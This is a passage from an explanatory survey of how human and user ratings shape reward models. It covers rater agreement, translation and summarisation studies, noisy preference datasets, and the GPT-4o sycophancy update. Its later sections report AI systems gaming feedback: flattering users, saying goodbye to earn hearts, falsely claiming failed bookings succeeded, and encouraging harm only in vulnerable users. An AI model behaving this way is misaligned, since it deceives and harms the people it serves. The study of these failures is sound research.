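Adding up rewards for parts can also change the length of the policy's outputs. Each sentence in that experiment received a reward of 0.5 if the reward model found no factual error and -0.5 if it did. If 75% of sentences pass, every extra sentence adds 0.25 on average, whether or not the answer needs it. The relevance reward limited this effect. When the researchers removed that reward, answers became about 76% longer and filled up with copied source text. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that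 step rewards can encourage needlessly long reasoning unless something constrains the whole output.

Multiplying the scores of a text's parts tends to give longer texts lower scores. Lightman and colleagues scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If each probability is 95%, a ten-step solution scores 0.60 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.36. Longer solutions have more chances to go wrong, but a correct solution also scores lower if it spells out more of its steps.

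Coherence is harder to assess from this evidence. Incoherence made up only about 1% of the errors that Wu and colleagues' workers marked. Such errors may have been rare in answers of around a hundred words, or people looking for faulty spans may miss problems that are visible only when they read the whole text.

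## Recruited raters: how consistent they are and what models learn from them

In the simulations and flip experiments, researchers chose the errors and knew the true score, but they have no true score to check real people's ratings against. They can still measure how well raters agree with each other and with themselves, then train a model on the ratings and see whether it improves.

### Measuring agreement

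Two raters who give almost everything a 3 will agree often, but their ratings reveal little about the texts. *Krippendorff's alpha* allows for this by comparing two kinds of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores on a scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever texts they belong to. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1. An alpha of 0 means two ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

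Suppose three people score four translations from 1 to 5:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater C | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A and B always differ by one point, so $D_o$ is 1. $D_e$ for their eight ratings is 3.43, which gives an alpha of 0.71, even though they rank the texts identically. A and C differ by two points on two texts and by one point on the other two. Their $D_o$ is 2.5 and their $D_e$ is 3.29, so alpha is 0.24.

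*Standardising* replaces each rating with the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that rater's average. This makes A's and B's ratings identical and raises their alpha to 1. It raises alpha for A and C only from 0.24 to 0.28, because they mostly disagree about which texts are good, and rescaling does not remove that disagreement.

Alpha is also, roughly, the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from differences between texts. By a standard formula, the average of $k$ people's ratings then has a reliability of

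$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

if their errors are independent. With an alpha of 0.25, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.57.

A bias that all raters share raises alpha, because raters who make the same mistake agree more. Suppose real differences in quality have a variance of 1 and the raters' random errors have a variance of 3, so alpha is 0.25. If all the raters also prefer some irrelevant feature, and this adds 1 to the variance between texts, alpha rises to 0.40.

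### Scores and comparisons for 800 translations

A translation system at eBay had failed to learn from users' star ratings. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether more carefully collected ratings would work better. They took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations, one from a system trained on general text and the other from a system adapted to TED talks. They picked the pairs that differed most in quality, according to an automatic score, and least in length. This left little room for length bias and should have made the comparisons easier than usual.

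Sixteen people scored the 800 translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). In a separate task, fourteen people chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. All were university students who knew both languages well, and none saw a reference translation. To measure how consistent each person's judgments were, the researchers showed 200 of the translations and 100 of the pairs twice, in different sections of the task.

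| Feedback | Raters | Alpha between raters | Average alpha within a rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 16 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Scores, standardised | 16 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised scores, most consistent raters | 8 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Standardised scores, most disputed translations removed | 16 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Comparisons | 14 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons, most consistent raters | 5 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
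| Comparisons, most disputed pairs removed | 14 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Agreement between raters was about equally low in both tasks. Raters seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 versus 0.40), but with so few raters the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

The alphas within and between raters also give a rough breakdown of the variation in the ratings. In the standardised scores, about 28% reflects judgments that raters shared, about 12% reflects personal views that stayed the same from one showing to the next, and the remaining 60% reflects raters contradicting themselves. For comparisons, the shares are about 24%, 27% and 49%. Standardising can remove only differences in how harsh or lenient raters are and how much of the scale they use, so it helped much less than dropping the raters who contradicted themselves most.

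The 0.51 is probably a little high, because the researchers tried a range of cut-offs for self-agreement. The one they report kept half of the raters. For comparisons, they had to drop nine of the fourteen raters to reach 0.39. Comparisons also have no scale to standardise, although raters may still differ in habits such as how readily they say "no preference".

Raters found comparing translations slightly easier than scoring them, giving the tasks 5.7 and 4.8 respectively on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Scorers struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and to judge long sentences with a few serious mistakes. They agreed most on obvious faults, such as a medical device that became an "abalone aed". They disagreed far more about "Find out how you would survive", which correctly translates the first of two sentences but omits the second. Raters comparing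 translations had trouble when the two were similar or similarly bad.

Scores and comparisons may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people's ratings of two responses disagreed with their ranking of the same two in 60% of cases, and the same was true of AI raters. Some of these conflicts may come from tied scores, since two responses can both deserve a 4 when one is slightly better. But since 1971 psychologists have also documented reversals, in which people choose A over B and then give B the higher rating. The difference between a model trained on scores and one trained on comparisons is therefore only partly due to reliability.

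### From the ratings to a better translator

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback. For the scores, they standardised each person's ratings, averaged them over raters, rescaled the averages from 0 to 1, and minimised the squared error of the predictions. For the comparisons, they fitted the logistic model to the share of raters who preferred each translation.

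The researchers tested the reward models on 1,314 other translations by measuring how well the predicted rewards correlated with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into its reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on human scores and 0.13 for the one trained on human comparisons (ignoring the minus sign, since fewer edits are better). With simulated feedback computed from references, it was 0.26 for scores and 0.13 for comparisons. These correlations are weak, and the researchers suspected that the models had overfitted the small dataset.

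The last step was to improve the general translation system on TED talks. For each sentence, the policy sampled five translations, and the reward model scored them. The researchers subtracted a running average from these scores before updating the policy. They also tried training directly on the 800 rated translations, without a reward model. The table gives test scores in BLEU.

| Training | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
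|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Directly on the 800 rated translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model from comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model from scores | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Reward model from scores by the 8 most consistent raters | – | 28.1 |
| A clean score for every sampled translation | 32.5 | – |

Human scores improved the system by 1.1 points and human comparisons by 0.8. Unlimited clean scores would have added 5.5, but noise in the human ratings explains very little of that gap. Replacing the human scores for the same 800 translations with clean ones raised the gain only from 1.1 to 1.2, even though the clean scores and the test both used BLEU. The main obstacle was that a reward model can't learn to judge every possible translation from 800 examples.

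The noise did so little harm because the reward model was trained on scores averaged across raters. The published examples and statistics suggest that every rater scored every translation, which would give about 16,000 individual scores for the 800 translations. With an alpha of 0.28, the average of 16 scores has a reliability of 0.86. Averaging over 16 people reduces the human variance to a sixteenth, and noise with a fifth of that variance was already harmless in the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues.

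The same formula explains why filtering raters added almost nothing. Keeping the eight most consistent people raised alpha to 0.51 but halved the number of scores in each average, so reliability rose only from 0.86 to 0.89. For comparisons, going from fourteen people to five lowers reliability from about 0.81 to 0.76. In the experiment, filtering slightly improved the reward model trained on scores and slightly worsened the one trained on comparisons. Filtering would matter more with only one rating per text, but then removing a rater would leave that rater's texts with no ratings.

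Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that scores are easier to learn from than comparisons. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they trained both reward models mostly on BLEU scores rather than human ratings. To prevent overfitting, they added 90,000 translations of general text with BLEU scores and drew about four in five training batches from these. For the comparison model, they turned the BLEU scores into preferences with the logistic formula. Because the scores were on a scale from 0 to 1, this made most of the model's training labels close to 50–50. Simulated comparisons produced the same 27.8 BLEU as human ones, which also suggests that the method limited the result more than the raters did.

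The extra data also makes it unclear how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human ratings. A reward model trained only on the 90,000 BLEU scores might have produced some of it, but the researchers don't report testing one, or testing one with shuffled ratings. The study is small, with at most 30 participants, one language pair and one kind of text. It does show that a system can improve when its reward model learns partly from carefully collected human scores.

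Here too, it might have been better to rate new texts than to rate the same ones repeatedly. Rating 16,000 translations once each would have given the reward model twenty times as many examples.

### Shortcuts and quality control in summarisation

Two OpenAI projects on summarisation show that what models learn depends heavily on what raters pay attention to. The first, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), trained language models on people's choices between alternative texts. Raters liked the resulting summaries, but the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied sentences from the input, skipping irrelevant opening passages, and rephrased nothing.

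The researchers suspected that raters were taking shortcuts. Checking a rewritten summary against an article takes effort, whereas a copied sentence is almost certain to be accurate, so a hurried rater who penalises errors will tend to favour copying. If most raters do this, they will agree with each other, and a high alpha would not reveal the bias.

Confident wording can mislead raters in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness changed how many factual errors people thought they saw, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. Their preliminary evidence suggests that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive, as one would expect if raters overlook errors in confident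 text.

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a programming mistake that flipped the sign of the reward in a task where the model continued a piece of text, so training favored the outputs that people rated lowest. In terms of flipped yes/no ratings, this is the extreme case $c = -1$. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text and did so consistently, so the model soon wrote nothing else.

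In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues responded to the copying problem with much closer quality control. They trained their raters, stayed in contact, answered questions and regularly checked the raters' choices against their own. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%, so the hired raters could apply the researchers' criteria about as well as the researchers could.

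Agreement of 73% implies an error rate below 27% if every comparison has a right answer and two people make independent errors at the same rate $e$. They then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which equals 0.73 when $e$ is about 0.16. In the flip experiments by Gao and colleagues, error rates of that size did only moderate harm.

People preferred summaries from a trained policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated reference summaries. The policies tended to write longer summaries than the references, and adjusting for length lowered the preference for them by about five percentage points. The project also used larger models than the 2019 work and a different training procedure, so the results don't show how much the quality control contributed.

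### How much of a public dataset is noise

Few developers can supervise their raters so closely, and many use public datasets instead. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much noise five of these datasets contain.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | people | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
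| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |

The researchers measured noise with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's prediction contradicts it with enough confidence. The figures give the flagged labels as a share of all labels. Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong, so the figures are not error rates.

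Like the corrected loss of Wang and colleagues, the method does not account for honest disagreement among raters. Pan and colleagues assume that each response has one true preference value and treat any departure from it as noise, so a model that has learned the majority view may flag a minority's sincere labels.

For the two datasets at the top, SHP and HH-RLHF, the format may matter more than the raters. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from a label on each single response, but these datasets contain comparisons. HH-RLHF has 160,800 comparisons in its training set, and the analysis covers 321,600 samples, exactly twice as many, which suggests that every winning response was labelled good and every losing one bad. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labelled bad, and a model that correctly scored it as good would contradict the label, although the rater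 made no mistake. SHP's preferences also come from votes on Reddit comments, not from people recruited to judge them.

If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF really were flipped at random, no reward model could predict more than 61% of its held-out labels in the long run. Reward models usually exceed 61% on this dataset.

Cleanlab flagged fewer than 4% of HelpSteer's labels, but this low figure does not guarantee quality either. When Pan and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer with only 5% of the labels flipped, their best method explained just 38% of the variation in the unaltered test labels, compared with 79% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Cleanlab flags only labels that a model confidently contradicts, so it will flag few in a dataset where the model is seldom confident.

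Pan and colleagues' own method, SelectiveRM, discards the same share of the data as was flagged and keeps the labels that best match those of similar texts. This should remove isolated mistakes, but also honest minority opinions. If raters misjudge a whole class of similar texts in the same way, however, their labels match and stay in the data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise looks like a systematic pattern.

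### When a rater's answers conflict

Researchers can check a label against the same person's other answers instead of against a model's prediction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

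Raters sometimes contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses on a hundred-point scale, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. But they selected the cases for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical exchanges received consistent scores, so we can't tell from these cases how common such inconsistency is.

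They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs. That figure may be too high, because the researchers matched pairs by the similarity of their *prompts*, and PRISM raters often scored several models' answers to the same prompt. If the count includes such pairs, many of the "conflicts" are different scores for different answers.

PluriHarms provides cleaner evidence. For three pairs of requests that a single researcher judged equivalent, 71% of people's scores differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. Three pairs are too few to represent harmful requests in general.

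The best-known result is the effect of removing inconsistent raters. According to the paper's abstract, this reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but the details of the paper support smaller effects.

The 13 points are the difference between the average rating from the more consistent half of the raters and the average from the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between theirs, so removing either half moves it by only about 6.6 points.

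To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority. In an appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be 11.3%. Together the counts make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them, though the researchers don't explain how they calculated it. They also report no control in which they remove half of the raters at random, which would change some verdicts on close cases too.

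The measure of inconsistency raises a further problem. It doesn't use repeated questions. For each rater, the researchers took all the prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the rater's own scores}}$$

A low value counts as consistent, but prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who condemns every request about self-harm gets a low value, while one who separates requests for safety advice from requests for methods may get a value near 1. Raters with low values also gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive. It could equally mean that strict raters judge by topic and permissive ones by the particular request. In that case, filtering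 would remove people who make useful distinctions.

Repeated questions avoid this difficulty. The paper suggests repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. But a person can be perfectly consistent while judging the wrong thing. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat their own answers exactly and still disagree with each other. The paper recommends interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect this.

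Whether filtering or weighting by such measures leads to better reward models is, as Ghafouri and colleagues say, still an open question.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

In a recent preprint, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) did train models this way, but they measured reliability differently. They estimated each rater's reliability and each response's quality together, using comparisons that were each judged by several people. Raters could judge either response better or the two equal.

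The program starts with a provisional verdict for each comparison and counts how often each rater gives each answer when a given verdict is true. It uses these counts to revise the verdicts, then recounts, and repeats this until the numbers barely change. A rater's reliability is their average chance of reporting the true verdict.

A reliable rater can outweigh several unreliable ones. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and two people who are right 60% of the time choose response A while one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The odds in favour of A are $(0.6/0.4)^2 \times (0.1/0.9) = 0.25$, so there is an 80% probability that B is better.

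The method drops comparisons whose estimated verdict is a tie and weights the rest in training according to how much reliable raters agree. In the main version, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.5, so disputed comparisons still have considerable influence.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with two language models, two datasets and three ways of training on comparisons, including DPO. A language model judged the results against fixed responses from older GPT-4 models. The method beat simple majority voting on 32 of 36 measurements, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and lost narrowly on the other four. With DPO and Llama-3-8B on the MultiPref dataset, for example, the win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the weights it was 45.4%, so the revised verdicts accounted for more of the gain than the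 weighting.

MultiPref identifies its 227 raters. Their estimated reliability averaged 0.65, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of the few raters below 0.4 had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so dismissing them as careless would often be wrong. The method also measures reliability against the raters' own consensus. If most of them favour long answers, a rater who correctly prefers a short one looks unreliable and loses influence.

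The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of ratings as one person, attributing all first ratings to "rater 1" and so on. They found differences between the positions and argue that these capture something useful. Still, each position may combine ratings from many people, and the gains on this dataset can't come from knowing which raters are careful.

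A simpler explanation for part of the gains is that the method removes close cases. It treats 32% of HelpSteer2 comparisons as ties and discards them, compared with 12% under majority voting. On MultiPref, the share rises from 12% to 29%. Gao and colleagues had already found that discarding close pairs helps when errors are concentrated among them. Huang and colleagues tested a related explanation by removing the MultiPref comparisons that raters said they were least confident about. This raised the win rate on difficult prompts from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain, without estimating which raters were reliable.

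## Ratings from users of deployed products

Unlike recruited raters, who follow instructions and work through the texts they are given, users of a product rate when they feel like it and may be reacting to something other than the text. But their ratings are free and arrive in huge numbers, so companies have trained on them, with mixed results.

### Star ratings at eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used ratings from eBay's Spanish site, which shows machine translations of English product titles. Customers who moved the mouse over a title saw the English original and a five-star scale for rating the translation. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. A third of the titles had several ratings, which the researchers averaged, and 58% of all titles had five stars.

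Three bilingual experts then rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings (−0.05). The experts also hardly agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement. This kind of kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as a complete disagreement, so it understates the experts' consistency.

Noise in the expert ratings can't explain their lack of correlation with the user ratings. Even if a single expert's true reliability were 0.12, the average of three experts would have a reliability of 0.29, and perfect user ratings would correlate with that average at about 0.54. With 1,000 titles, chance moves a correlation by only about 0.03.

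However, the published examples suggest that the experts weren't a reliable standard. The translation of one charger's title left out "Universal 4in1 Dual USB". The experts rated it 4.33 on average, although their instructions reserved 4 and 5 for translations that kept all the information. In a title listing three bean varieties, the system split up the name "Purple King" and moved "King" to the end. Users gave that translation 1 star, and the experts 4.66. Three other annotators judged whether 2,000 user ratings were reasonable. By majority vote they accepted 42.3%, and tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

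The researchers suggest that customers may have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation, and that some may have rated maliciously. Customers who need a translation would also have trouble checking it, because that requires reading the English original.

The researchers tried to improve a translation system that had not been trained on product titles. They weighted the probability of each logged translation by its star rating minus a running average, and repeated the run with the ratings shuffled between titles. They also trained a reward model on the stars. In other runs, they trained the system to imitate the logged translations, without using the stars as rewards. The table gives the results, along with the share of customers' search words that appeared in the translated titles.

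| Training | BLEU | Search words matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Star ratings | 28.19 | – |
| Shuffled star ratings | 28.19 | – |
| Star ratings with a reward model | 28.41 | – |
| Imitating all rated titles | 34.47 | 62.9% |
| Imitating five-star titles only | 34.35 | – |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | – |
| Imitating all titles clicked after a search | 34.39 | 63.2% |
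| Imitating clicked titles, with a reward for search words | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Real ratings worked no better than shuffled ones, and neither improved the system. But the method could learn from better scores. In a simulation that used clean BLEU scores as ratings, it reached 30.19, compared with 28.20 with shuffled scores.

The reward model did not help because its predictions correlated only weakly with users' star ratings (0.12, compared with 0.88 when the researchers trained it on simulated scores). Training the policy against it raised the predicted rating from 53.93 to 55.42, but the number of edits needed to turn each translation into its reference also rose, from 57.6 to 64.3 per hundred words. The researchers found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

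Imitating five-star titles raised the score by about six points. A random selection of the same size did almost as well, and using every title did slightly better. The differences among the three were not significant, so the gain does not show that the system learned from the ratings. The logged translations came from eBay's production system, so the new system was learning product vocabulary from an existing one.

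### What shoppers searched for

The same study had more success with customers' searches. When a customer typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, found matching products, and displayed their titles in Spanish. If the customer clicked on a title, the researchers stored it with the query. They removed cases where the query translation was unchanged or had little in common with the English title, which left 164,065 titles.

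The reward depended on whether the words of a translation appeared in the query. For example, one customer searched for "candado bicicleta" ("bicycle lock"). The displayed title included "bicicleta" but used "cerradura" for "lock", so it matched only half of the query. A title containing only the query would get the highest reward, so the researchers combined this reward with imitation of the logged titles.

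This run had the highest BLEU score of those trained on eBay's logs, 34.52, but a run that imitated the same titles without the query reward scored 34.39. The reward mainly affected vocabulary, raising the share of matched search words from 63.2% to 68.1%. The system learned to translate "drill" as "taladro" and a drill's "attachment" as "accesorio" instead of "adjuntos", a word for email attachments. It also made new mistakes, such as translating make-up "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

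Researchers call a measurement *reliable* if repeating it gives similar results, and *valid* if it measures what they want to know. Averaging can make ratings more reliable, but a thousand ratings of a product's picture would still be useless for judging its translation. In terms of flipped yes/no ratings, the eBay stars behaved as if $c$ were close to zero. A search query is more valid evidence about vocabulary than a star rating because the customer types it before seeing the translation and has a good reason to choose the right word.

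The two signals also differ in ways other than validity. The query reward applied to single words, which makes credit assignment easier, and more than twice as many titles had queries as had stars. The program could also use a query to score translations that the customer never saw, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation on the page. For each title, it sampled five new translations and scored them all.

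### Who chooses to rate

Even when users rate the right thing, those who rate may not be typical. Suppose a share $q$ of users are satisfied with a text. A satisfied user rates it with probability $a_1$ and a dissatisfied one with probability $a_0$. The share of positive ratings is then

$$\frac{q\,a_1}{q\,a_1 + (1-q)\,a_0}$$

If 60% of users are satisfied and they are twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied users, 75% of the ratings are positive. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate, only 43% are. As long as the two groups' probabilities of rating, $a_1$ and $a_0$, are the same for every text, better texts still get a higher share of positive ratings. The effect is the same as having a lenient or harsh rater.

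The order of outputs can change when some kinds of text invite more ratings than others. Suppose a factual answer satisfies 80% of users, and 1% of the satisfied and 2% of the dissatisfied rate it. An encouraging message satisfies 60%, and 4% of the satisfied and 1% of the dissatisfied rate it. This systematic bias gives the factual answer 67% positive ratings and the encouraging message 86%.

Treating silence as a rating of zero creates a similar problem, because the reward then depends on $q\,a_1$, the chance that a user is both satisfied and reacts. In the example, this chance is 0.8% for the factual answer and 2.4% for the encouraging message.

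### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users add to messages. Users add a heart by pressing and holding a message, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one when they say goodbye.

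The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with users returning. When the share of hearts in a new user's feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning more hearts would make people return.

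One reward model was trained on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. In 85% of comparisons, it scored a message that got a heart above one that didn't. Some of this accuracy may come from the conversation rather than the response, since a user who is saying thank you is probably more likely to add a heart whatever the chatbot writes. Even so, the average predicted score was a good guide to how users would react to a whole model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests.

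To train the policy, the researchers combined this reward model with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They generated four responses to each prompt and trained on the best one. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
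| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts clearly produced more hearts. The aggressive version raised the number from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. The evidence for the moderate version is weaker. The reported 95% interval for its gain is 0.7% to 18.7%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many.

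The main change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and included more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found the reward model poor at telling factual responses from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data helped little, so they relied on the safety reward to correct this bias.

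The researchers had checked whether the reward model scored long responses higher, and response length barely changed in training. But messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, and the policy learned this pattern. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a version trained on hearts replied to a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished the user a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The researchers did not see the moderate version do this, although it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline.

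They suggest rewarding a response for hearts only when it also has a high helpfulness score. Training would then reward a goodbye when the user was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting.

### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please is called *sycophancy*. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

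OpenAI published two accounts of the update within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated newer data.

OpenAI's explanation of the update's sycophancy is an inference. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause it. OpenAI believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Neither account reports a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is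 unknown.

A small change in weights can reverse which response training favours. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.2 more than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 0.3 more. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.10. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, even though the thumbs are no more biased than before.

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a live test, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

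The live tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two responses, and patterns of use. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, a model trained on these ratings will also do well in a test that counts them. The testers noticed the problem because they judged the model by something other than its popularity.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, and take testers' impressions more seriously even when the numbers looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users. It did not say it would stop using thumbs ratings, but it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be difficult, since Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as whether users return can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

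### Training on users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update changed the model's default behaviour for everyone. A model could also learn to behave badly only with users who reward bad behaviour, which would be harder to notice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models simulating the users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, in four kinds of conversation, where users asked for help with a personal problem, for a booking, for advice about a risky action, or for an opinion on politics.

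In each round, the policy talked to the simulated users, and a second model scored each response from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The program labelled the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest sixteenth as thumbs down. It then trained the policy to make responses like the first group more likely and those like the second less likely, and repeated the process with the new policy.

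When every user rewarded harmful behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people to use drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal-problem conversations vulnerable. The background text given to the policy described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

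Nearly all of the wrong ratings came from one recognisable group, so an average error rate of 2% did more harm than it would have if the errors were random. Good ratings from the other 98% didn't correct the behaviour, because the policy could learn a different response for each group. It could do this even when the description didn't mention gullibility. In another test, where half of the users were vulnerable, the only difference between the groups was their favourite colour, and the policy learned to target those who liked red.

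When the opening messages gave no clue about whether a user was vulnerable, the policy had to work this out during the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

The way the simulation selected ratings may have made targeting vulnerable users easier. If the program ranked all users' conversations together and vulnerable users gave the highest scores, 2% of the users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. But real products may have a similar imbalance, since delighted users may be more likely to leave a rating.

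Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, but those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

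The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy instead learned to discourage people from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

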